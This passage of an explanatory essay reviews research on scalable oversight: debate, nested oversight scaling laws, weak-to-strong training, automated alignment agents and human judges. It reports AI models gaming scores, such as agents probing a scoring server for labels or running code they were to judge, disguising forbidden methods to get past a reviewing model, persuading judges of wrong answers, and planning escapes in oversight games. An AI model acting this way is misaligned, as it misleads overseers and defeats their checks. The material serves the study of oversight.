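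*The Oversight Game* (2025) restates the main theoretical result, that with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. The result depends on the honest debater being able to find its opponent's mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater can prevent this by breaking its case into many steps, exactly one of which is wrong, in a way that leaves neither side able to work out which. The paper's remedy is to have the other debater estimate how likely each step is to be right. If there are 100 steps and nobody can find the wrong one, the other debater can give each a 99% chance, and the dishonest debater can't show that any particular estimate is far off.

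Real judges are less reliable than the theory suggests. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technologies. They selected participants so that about half began with a mistaken view of the subject. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share of correct choices from 41.3% to 57.6%, so people still chose the false statement more than four times in ten. Questioning a single AI that argued for one side didn't help. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could have been chance.

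Debate can also move judges in the wrong direction. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon or logical fallacies. That side gained 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The figure may overstate what an ordinary debater would achieve, because the experiment kept only debates whose manipulation had swayed at least one AI judge. However, training a debater to win would reward it for finding styles that work.

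Researchers have started to test that kind of training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the only judge. They designed the setup to resemble a company using its previous generation of model to train the next. Without debate, the model learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers, and its accuracy declined as training went on. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing 45% of the gap with training on the correct answers.

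This is the best evidence that an older model can keep supervising a newer one that has overtaken it, though mathematics is a favourable case because every answer is either right or wrong. The judge never improved and no human took part, so the experiment tests only a small part of Christiano's scheme. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that a full safety argument for debate needs assumptions about how training explores and what it converges to, which experiments of this kind don't test.

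The training also worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critic's objections. In early runs without a limit, the critic made its objections longer and longer and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but it also restricts a critic that needs more space to explain a real flaw. A judge of successors would need longer explanations most when the flaw was subtle.

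## A calculation of how many oversight steps are best

The earlier calculation of how reliable each check must be assumed the same failure rate for any size of step between generations. But a judge should find it easier to examine a system only slightly more capable than itself, so a company that takes smaller steps should get better checks, though it also has to pass more of them. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate the number of checks that would work best if time were no constraint. The counting rule instead gives the maximum number that fit into the available time.

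Engels and his colleagues at MIT study nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted system oversees a stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees one stronger still. This has the same inductive structure as the reply. They wanted to quantify its failure rate, as regulators do for other dangerous technologies. The United States requires civil aircraft to have a fatality rate below one per 100,000 flight hours, and nuclear reactors to have less than a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year.

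### Rating the overseer and its opponent

Engels and colleagues treat each check as a contest between an overseer, which they call the Guard, and a usually more capable adversary called Houdini, which tries to get past it. They score both sides with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the overseer has rating G and the adversary has rating H, then

chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

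Two players with equal ratings each win half the time. A player who is 400 points behind wins one contest in eleven, or about 9%. Only the difference between ratings matters, so adding 100 points to everyone's rating doesn't change anyone's chance of winning.

The group had 14 language models play against one another. It used the results to give each model two ratings in every game, one as overseer and one as adversary, because a model can be good at catching deception and poor at carrying it out. It measured general ability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick which of two models' answers they prefer.

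They then assumed that skill at a game depends on general ability in three stages. Below some level of ability, a player can't play at all. Above it, skill rises in a straight line with general ability. At some higher level, skill stops rising because the game can't be played any better, as with experts at noughts and crosses.

Engels and colleagues tested this shape with a game in which two players take turns counting upwards by one to four numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win with the right strategy. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings were flat at first, then rose, then levelled off, as the assumption predicts. Engels and colleagues suggest that the models that didn't fit the curve had high Chatbot Arena ratings because people liked their style, not because they were more intelligent.

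### Results from four games

The main experiments used four games that resemble parts of real oversight. The table gives the success rates from the abstract of the conference version of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. The rates are for an overseer that starts 400 points below the final system in general ability, and each assumes the best number of checks for that game.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | How skill changed with general ability | Success rate at a 400-point gap |
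|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true answer after two models argue for opposite sides | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group by discussion and voting | Overseers improved faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw that another model has put into a program | Adversaries improved faster, from a lower start | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Plan how to contain an AI that is planning its escape | Overseers improved faster | 9.4% |

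The overseer's success rate is by far the highest in Debate, but it is only 1.7 percentage points above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. A random player would almost never win the other games, so the lower rates there reflect at least some skill.

These numbers are also extrapolations. The weakest model in the experiments, a small Llama model from Meta, had a general rating of 1103, and the strongest, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, had 1377. The largest gap between any two models was therefore 274 points, well short of 400. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines beyond the data and assumed that no player would reach a plateau, although their theory says that players eventually do. The results are weak evidence on whether the true figure for Mafia is 13.5% or, for example, 25%. They are better evidence on the direction of the trends, which differ from game to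 game.

### Dividing the gap into steps

Suppose developers divide the gap into n equal steps. The first overseer examines a system one step above it. If the check succeeds, that system oversees the next one, and so on up to the target. Every check has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each check, as in the earlier arithmetic.

In the simplest case, a one-point gain in general ability adds one point to both kinds of skill. Let D be the total gap in general ability, and let A be the overseer's built-in advantage, meaning how far it would outscore an adversary of equal general ability. The paper's formula then becomes

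chance that all n checks succeed = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))^n

A larger n makes D/n smaller, which makes each check easier, but it also raises the bracket to a higher power. The table shows the results for a gap of 400 points. The advantages are illustrative and don't come from any of the four games.

| Number of checks | No advantage | Advantage of 300 points | Advantage of 600 points |
|---|---|---|---|
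| 1 | 9.1% | 36.0% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 41.0% | 82.6% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 37.8% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 33.3% | 80.3% |

If the overseer has an advantage of 300 points and there is only one check, the adversary still outscores it by 100 points, and the overseer wins 36% of the time. With two checks, the overseer has a 100-point lead in each, so it wins each one 64% of the time and both 41% of the time. With four checks, it wins each one 76% of the time, but all four only 33% of the time.

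When neither the overseer nor the AI it checks has an advantage, every extra check makes the outcome worse. Engels and colleagues prove that one check is best in this case, and their simulations suggest that the same holds whenever deceiving is easier than judging.

Gradual progress therefore helps in this model only up to a point, and only if judging is easier than deceiving by a wide enough margin. For a gap of 400 points, a second check helps only if the overseer's advantage is above about 174 points, meaning the overseer beats an equally able adversary at least 73% of the time.

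Engels and colleagues also calculate that the best number of checks approaches one for every 174 points of gap as the overseer's advantage becomes very large. Overseers with smaller advantages do best with larger steps. For a gap of 1,500 points, the rule gives 8.6 checks, and the simulations gave nine.

A wider gap calls for more checks, but the extra checks don't fully make up for it. With an advantage of 300 points and a gap of 800, the best number of checks is four, each covering 200 points. The chance that all four succeed is 17%, compared with 41% for the 400-point gap, where the best number is two checks of the same size. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the group's shorter online summary, puts the chance of success in the group's games at almost zero once the gap exceeds about 1,000 points, except in Debate, where it levels off at about 50%.

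In the real games, the overseer's and adversary's skills rise at different rates as general ability increases. In Mafia, debate and Wargames, the overseer's skill rises faster, so its advantage grows up the chain and the best number of checks increases with the gap. In Backdoor Code, the overseer starts ahead but the adversary's skill rises faster. Two checks are best for a middling range of gaps and one is best for large gaps, because adding checks doesn't help if the later overseers are at a disadvantage.

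Oversight in the four games falls far short of the standards of aviation or nuclear power. In the simplified formula, a 99% chance of closing a 400-point gap requires an advantage of about 1,120 points, enough for an overseer to beat an equally able adversary about 630 times for every loss. This suggests that developers would gain more from making judging easier, for example by giving the overseer access to the other system's internal workings, than from adjusting the number of checks. Engels and colleagues similarly recommend tasks that favour the overseer from the start and on which it improves faster than its adversary.

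### One number for ability

The calculation depends on a single number predicting how well a system judges, and later studies give mixed evidence on this. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how well one model can tell whether another's answers are right. A bigger ability gap in the checking model's favour helped on trivia questions, but had no significant relationship with success on school mathematics or a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. On the multiple-choice test, the best pairs were models of the same size from different families. The study concerns honest mistakes, not deception, but it suggests that an overseer's differences from the system it examines can matter as much as its ability. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) also found no link between nine models' general ability and how much they missed as monitors, though with so few models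 it could have detected only a very strong link.

If judging skill doesn't follow general ability, the lines that Engels and colleagues extend to a gap of 400 points could change slope at any point. Their more modest finding, that some tasks favour the overseer and others the system it examines, doesn't depend on those lines. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a study of deception in negotiations between stronger and weaker models, builds on this finding.

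### Whether every generation is a new threat

The formula assumes that the system at each step is hostile and tries to evade its overseer, whatever happened at the step before. An overseer with a 300-point advantage would lose 15% of its contests against a system exactly as able as itself, so the formula gives a company that examined the same unchanged model ten times an 81% chance of failing at least once. But if the model was safe the first time, it is still safe the tenth time.

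Suppose instead that hostility comes from the changes between generations, with a 10% chance that it appears somewhere along the 400-point gap and each step's share of that risk proportional to its size. If the overseer has a 300-point advantage, the chance that a hostile system appears and gets through is about 6.4% with one large check, 3.6% with two and 2.4% with four. More checks are always better here, because dividing the change adds no new danger and makes each check easier.

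The best number of checks therefore depends on how hostility arises. If a company trains each generation from scratch, each training run might produce new hostility, and the paper's formula is closer to the truth. If it makes small updates to a model it has already examined, the second version is more realistic, and it supports Christiano's point that dividing a change into parts need not make it more dangerous. Companies use both methods. Neither version covers a hostile tendency that was present from the beginning and that every check misses. Such a tendency would violate the reply's fourth condition.

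The formula also multiplies the chances at each step as if the results were independent. If both checks in the 300-point example succeeded or failed together, the chain would succeed 64% of the time, not 41%. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that links between steps could make errors grow or shrink. Researchers could easily misjudge these links. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that even if each piece of evidence is right, an overall safety assessment can be wrong if people misunderstand how the uncertainties in those pieces are related.

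### What happens after a check

In the model, the chain ends if the overseer loses one contest, and each contest it wins produces a trustworthy overseer for the next step. Both assumptions are questionable.

A lost contest isn't always fatal, since people may discover a flaw later and tighten their checks. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents a method that adjusts the checks automatically. Several weaker overseers score each action that a stronger AI agent proposes, and the method penalises actions that they rate very differently from a safe default, such as doing nothing. It increases the penalty after each harmful outcome and relaxes it after safe ones. In a test on software tasks, the weaker overseers held a deliberately misaligned agent close to the target rate of harm. But the method controls the average rate of harm over many actions,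 so it works only if people can see and survive the failures, and they may be unable to correct the checks once an AI has escaped them.

The calculation treats catching a deceiver and correcting it as the same event, so its assumption about won contests is too favourable to the reply. Spotting the hidden flaw in a program shows that the other model is untrustworthy, but the overseer still has no trustworthy model to use for the next check. Somebody has to retrain the bad model or build another, and the games leave out this work.

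There is also a theoretical objection to chains of overseers in general. According to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), a series of certificates, each showing that a system is safe at one stage, never adds up to a certificate that it will stay safe. Adding overseers of the overseers doesn't help, because each of them can change too. The result concerns methods that must work for every possible system, so Steinhardt's point about Rice's theorem applies here. Engels and colleagues claim only probabilities, so the result doesn't contradict them, but it does mean that a successful check can't replace later ones.

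### Games in place of real review

The games measure several things besides oversight. In Backdoor Code, models often wrote hidden flaws that didn't work, which counted against the adversary. More capable models produced more working flaws, but each working flaw was no harder to spot, so the adversaries improved through better programming rather than better deception. A reviewer of a real successor might not see the same trend, since a system that is already competent would no longer improve its score by making fewer programming errors.

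In Wargames, another language model judged whether each escape plan would succeed, and Engels and colleagues concede that planning an escape is very different from carrying one out. They left Claude 3.5 Haiku out of that game because it often refused to play. In every game, the adversaries deceived because they were instructed to. A model that had acquired hostile aims during training might be more persistent or harder to recognise. The researchers would have preferred to train models to behave that way, but they couldn't do so with the many models that are private.

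They hope that researchers will repeat the exercise in more realistic settings and use its failure rate to estimate the chance that people lose control of a superintelligent AI. They call this chance the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who is said to have estimated the odds that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. If people take this risk with each new generation, the half-life is the time after which there is an even chance that they have lost control. With a 10% risk per generation and a new generation every two months, the half-life is about 13 months. With a 1% risk, it is over 11 years. Releasing models less often lengthens the half-life only if the steps between models don't grow enough to make each check riskier.

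PC Gamer reported that Max Tegmark, one of the co-authors, has called on AI companies to calculate the constant. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026), he put the chance of losing control within a few decades at "way above 50%" if companies race without restraint. That is his own judgement, and the four games can't confirm or refute it. The failure rate in a contest against a hostile system equals the risk of losing control only if every new system is hostile, and the games don't measure how likely that is. They also don't rate human judges, because every overseer was a language model.

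## Experiments on whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger model

The games that Engels and colleagues studied ended in a verdict on a stronger system, but judges also influence models during training. Companies pay people to rate a chatbot's answers and train the model to give answers like those the raters prefer. Once the model knows more than the raters, the ratings will contain more mistakes. The model might learn those mistakes, or it might work out what the raters intended and do better than them. Researchers can already test this by replacing the raters with a small model.

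### Training on a weaker model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran this test at OpenAI on models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had used roughly ten million times as much computing power in training as the smallest. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, which gave a ceiling for what it could achieve. Their score is the share of the gap between the small model and this ceiling that the large model closes despite its flawed teacher:

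performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of answers right, the ceiling is 90%, and the large model trained on the small one's labels gets 75%. The large model has closed 15 points of a 30-point gap, so the score is 0.5. If it only matched the small model, the score would be 0.

Almost every student did better than its teacher. Burns and colleagues argue that a large model has already learned a lot about most tasks from its training text, so the labels only have to show it which of its abilities to use. How much of its full performance a student recovered varied widely between tasks.

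| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, including ethics and common sense | More than 20% even across very wide gaps, and often above 50% for the largest students | Encouraging the student to trust its own confident answers over the labels, which raised the figure for the widest gap from about 25% to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, above 40% for some small gaps | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
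| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10% | Extra training on the conversations without the labels, which added about 10 to 20 points |

Weak labels worked worst on the last task, which is the closest to judging a new generation because companies use such predictions to decide what behaviour to reward.

In chess, Burns and colleagues tested smaller steps by putting two intermediate models between the smallest and the largest, with each model labelling the training data for the next. This recovered more of the performance gap than training directly on the smallest model's labels, especially for the largest students. It helped only slightly on the language questions and not at all on people's preferences. Chess was the only task where recovery had fallen as the gap between the models widened, so it was the only one where the size of the step was the main problem. The procedure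 also didn't check whether each model was good enough to teach the next.

How well the student learns depends heavily on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. If the teacher mislabels examples at random, a student with enough data can still learn the task correctly. If the mistakes follow a pattern the student can predict, it may learn the pattern too. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the teacher's opinion to every question, so that the student could easily copy it. With plain training, the share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to almost nothing. With the method that encourages confidence, it fell from about 80% to 5%.

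Human mistakes probably resemble the second kind. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing should be good at predicting what people will believe, and it could learn to give its judges the answer they expect instead of the true one. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, but nothing in their earlier training had taught them to imitate small models. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their results may overstate how well weak supervision would work on much stronger systems.

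Their experiments and their plan for using the method also assume that the large model has no hidden goals before it sees the labels. This is the reply's fourth condition, a trustworthy starting point.

### Claude agents working on the same problem

Because the score is a single number, a program can propose a training method, measure the result and try again. In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on the problem this way. They used two small open models as teacher and student, and the main task was to predict which chat answers people prefer.

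Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result recovered 23% of the gap. The agents, which shared their findings through a forum, recovered 97% within five days. They worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use. Several of their methods used the large model's predictions to decide which labels to distrust. One estimated how likely each label was to be wrong from the small model's confidence and the large model's agreement with it, then corrected the labels before training on them.

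The 97% figure is inflated because the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked to the scoring server, which, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, made the test questions part of the search. Results on other tasks are a better guide. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, while their second-best recovered 75% on mathematics and made coding worse.

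The researchers then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues think the large model's preferences between answers were too weak a signal to correct the labels, and they had tried only one simple way of reading those preferences. After one failed attempt, it is still unclear whether the approach, which succeeded on small models, can work at scale.

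The agents also looked for ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Agents also worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score went up. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and new ones appeared after they changed the set-up to prevent the old ones. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries.

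People had chosen the problem, built the tests and defined the score. Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem with one objective measure of success and that most alignment problems are not so neat. Calculating the share of the gap recovered requires the correct answers. Nobody would have those answers for a system that people can't judge, so nobody could tell a method that recovers 97% from one that recovers 23%.

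### Repairing known faults

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents on a task closer to what safety teams do. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten kinds of fault in small open models, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. For each fault, a team had up to 48 hours to find a training method that improved the model's results on three to five safety tests without a clear loss of general ability. For all ten faults, the leading method also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and selected leading methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

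Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults. The agents searched for about six hours on average, and their best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while six researchers averaged 20%. The best human proposal came much closer to the agents' best method, which performed about 20% better.

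The human researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't improve them. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, and picking the best one exaggerates their performance. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They see it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

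All ten selected methods passed the check on general ability even though their scores for following instructions fell, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. They passed because the test was too small to distinguish such drops from chance.

In another experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, had about 60 hours to write training examples for a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's safety training. The researchers scored the resulting model with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations that might lead another to misbehave. Sonnet 5's best set of about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

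This looks like the process that the reply describes, with a small step between the two models and a measurable improvement. But the measurement covers only faults that people already know to look for. Chen and colleagues point out that a fault might be new in the most advanced models, or too minor in weaker ones for anyone to have written a test, which would leave agents with nothing to work on. They also didn't test whether the repairs survive further training on other tasks. Claude models did the research, approved the methods and, in the main experiments, ran the Petri audits, so a shared blind spot could have affected all three.

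Chen and colleagues also looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent retrained the same model to try for a lucky score. In eight, an agent disguised a forbidden method to try to get it past the reviewing model, and none of those methods reached the top three. Nobody had told the agents to deceive the reviewer, so this is useful evidence about a judge facing a model that is seeking its approval. However, the count includes only the attempts that Opus 4.8 caught, and Anthropic notes that Opus 4.8 tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, which future models might not do.

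Judging whether a model is safe to put into use is less well defined than raising a test score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that alignment research contains many tasks that are hard to supervise, so automated research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent is sabotaging it. People would then have to find the errors by reading the work, and the evidence so far suggests this is difficult. Three case studies from the research organisation Arcadia Impact, in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, describe runs that each produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes full of jargon. Researchers who read the logs often formed mistaken impressions.

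### People as judges

Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed earlier work and found that people may gain from a chatbot mainly by deferring to it. They also ran two studies of how well people judge answers from an AI that knows more than they do. Participants knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They got 55% right on their own. They could then question a chatbot whose initial answers were right on exactly three of the four. Afterwards they got 71% right, slightly worse than the 75% they would have scored by accepting its initial answers.

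Accuracy is a poor measure of a check, however, because someone who accepts every answer scores 75% and catches no mistakes. In the study, the chatbot was initially wrong on 192 of the questions, one per person, and people got 72 of these right. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot had itself supported the right answer during the conversation. Another 12 were due to slips, outside knowledge or apparent luck. In the remaining 40, people found contradictions in the chatbot's replies or pieced together the right answer from them. By that count, their questioning exposed about one in five of its mistakes, but they also rejected about 18% of its correct answers.

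Showing people a chatbot's arguments for both answers helped them when the chatbot was wrong, but didn't improve their overall accuracy. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would catch a competent deceiver, which would avoid contradicting itself.

The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. Those with the list got 73% right, and those without it got 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help, so better ones might have made a difference. Ten other people who did the research without AI also averaged 73%, and two of them beat all 106 participants.

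Checking GPT-4's answers online made people more confident in them, including the wrong ones, even in a group that earned $15 extra for most correct answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any of GPT-4's claims made people more confident in its conclusion. The researchers expect the same bias to affect people who assess whether a powerful model is telling the truth about its own alignment, since those people may start out believing the model. A company's staff could be especially prone to this bias because they have good reasons to hope that the new model passes.

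The participants were not experts, and the models are now old. Some forms of help have worked better. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites experiments in which AI-written criticism helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the criticism sometimes reported flaws that did not exist.

Debate also made people more accurate in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. People who felt very confident after a debate were right more often, so their confidence could help identify reliable verdicts. Their accuracy on related topics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference could easily have been chance, so it is less clear that they learned anything they could use elsewhere.

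In Recchia and colleagues' studies, the AI was trying to give the right answer. Other researchers have assigned an AI or human adviser to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges are less accurate with one such adviser than when they hear a debate, and that many mistakes in the human experiments happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Recchia and colleagues describe an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and so became less accurate. If the same holds for successors, each generation would be harder to judge than the last, unless the judges improved too.

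The experimenters knew the right answer and told these advisers to argue for a wrong one. None of these experiments asked people to approve or refuse a new model that was trying to win their approval. To score the judges in such a test, the experimenters would have to know whether the model was safe, most likely by planting a flaw themselves.

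## Who does the work of building each generation, 2021 to 2026

The people in Recchia and colleagues' experiments judged AI-written answers. Employees of AI companies increasingly judge the AI-produced code and experiments that go into the next model. In the reply, humans examine each generation from outside, which is easier if humans also built it, since builders know what they put in. Building a model involves writing code and running experiments, reviewing the results, and choosing what to try next. AI has taken over these kinds of work at very different speeds.

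### Writing the code and running the experiments

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's staff wrote code and documents themselves between 2021 and 2023, much like staff at any other technology company. From 2023 they asked chatbots for short pieces of code and pasted the answers into their own files. In 2025 coding agents began to edit whole files, and by mid-2026 agents could run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents.

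Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged into its shared codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, counting only the merged lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company considers this figure conservative because its records have gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the company's amended stock-market filing credits Claude with more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026. The filing may count contributions differently from the way the June report counted merged lines.

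From 2021 to 2024, the number of lines of code each engineer merged per day stayed about the same. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many as in 2024, and according to the filing, the average for the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The third-quarter figure must overstate it for the same reason.

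Claude has also become much better at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was.

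Most research problems have no such clear target, so Anthropic tracks them by having a Claude model read records of coding sessions and count a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this work would normally take two to three days.

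OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change. Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer hours than its people did. By mid-August they did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. So OpenAI can count a task as a success even if somebody had to steer it, while Anthropic's definition excludes sessions that needed correction.

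### Choosing what to try next

Anthropic thinks people are still better than AI at research judgement, which includes choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. In its weak-to-strong project, for example, people chose the problem.

To measure Claude's judgement, Anthropic examined sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked on open-ended problems with Claude. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models the session up to that point, and asked them what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. This copy preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, in 51% of cases, and the suggestion from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, in 64%.

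Since the researcher had gone wrong in all 129 cases, any sensible alternative had a good chance of looking better. Anthropic therefore ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both percentages held generally, researchers would have to go wrong at about 68% of all such moments for a model to make the better choice more than half the time, and at that rate they would finish very little.

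The test also favors the models because the judge knew how the researcher's choice had worked out, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so any problems with it had not shown up. The increase from 51% to 64% on the same set of moments is therefore more informative than either number alone. It suggests that the models are getting better at these decisions, at least as judged by another Claude.

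In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI had listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated how far AI automates each one, from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

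Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* instead gives the starting point as 1% in March.

"Leads" is a strong word for level 4, because a person still writes the prompt and an agent can lead a task it had no part in choosing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also notes that the ratings come from the company's own models. The models used Slack messages and other internal records to decide whether a person had directed Claude closely or only supervised it. These records may capture what an agent produced better than the thinking a person did before asking for it.

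OpenAI sorted the text its agents produce into Epoch AI's six categories of research work. The amount of text in every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. A plan takes far fewer words than a program, so that small share alone doesn't show that agents make few important decisions. But OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

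### How much faster research has become

All these figures come from the companies themselves. Claude judged Anthropic's session success rates, the comparison with researchers' choices and the automation index, and an AI classifier judged OpenAI's tasks. The companies directly measured the amount of code, the hours that agents worked and the speed of the training code. None of these figures measures how much faster research as a whole is going.

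In a March 2026 poll by Anthropic of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. In a wider survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected speed to rise more than value, and it saw tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were as large as people reported.

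METR (2026) also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support the company's case. METR thought Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

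Anthropic addressed this possibility in its next risk report, in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. The doubled pace that METR estimated in November doesn't contradict this, because METR compared the recent progress of Anthropic's models with their earlier progress, not research with and without AI. METR added that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

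Even on METR's higher estimate, the gain is tiny compared with the increase in code.

### Why review becomes the bottleneck

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, explains how this can happen. If only part of a job gets faster, the rest limits the speed of the whole. Let r be the share of the work that takes as long as before, and let s be how many times faster the remaining work becomes. Then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (r + (1 − r)/s)

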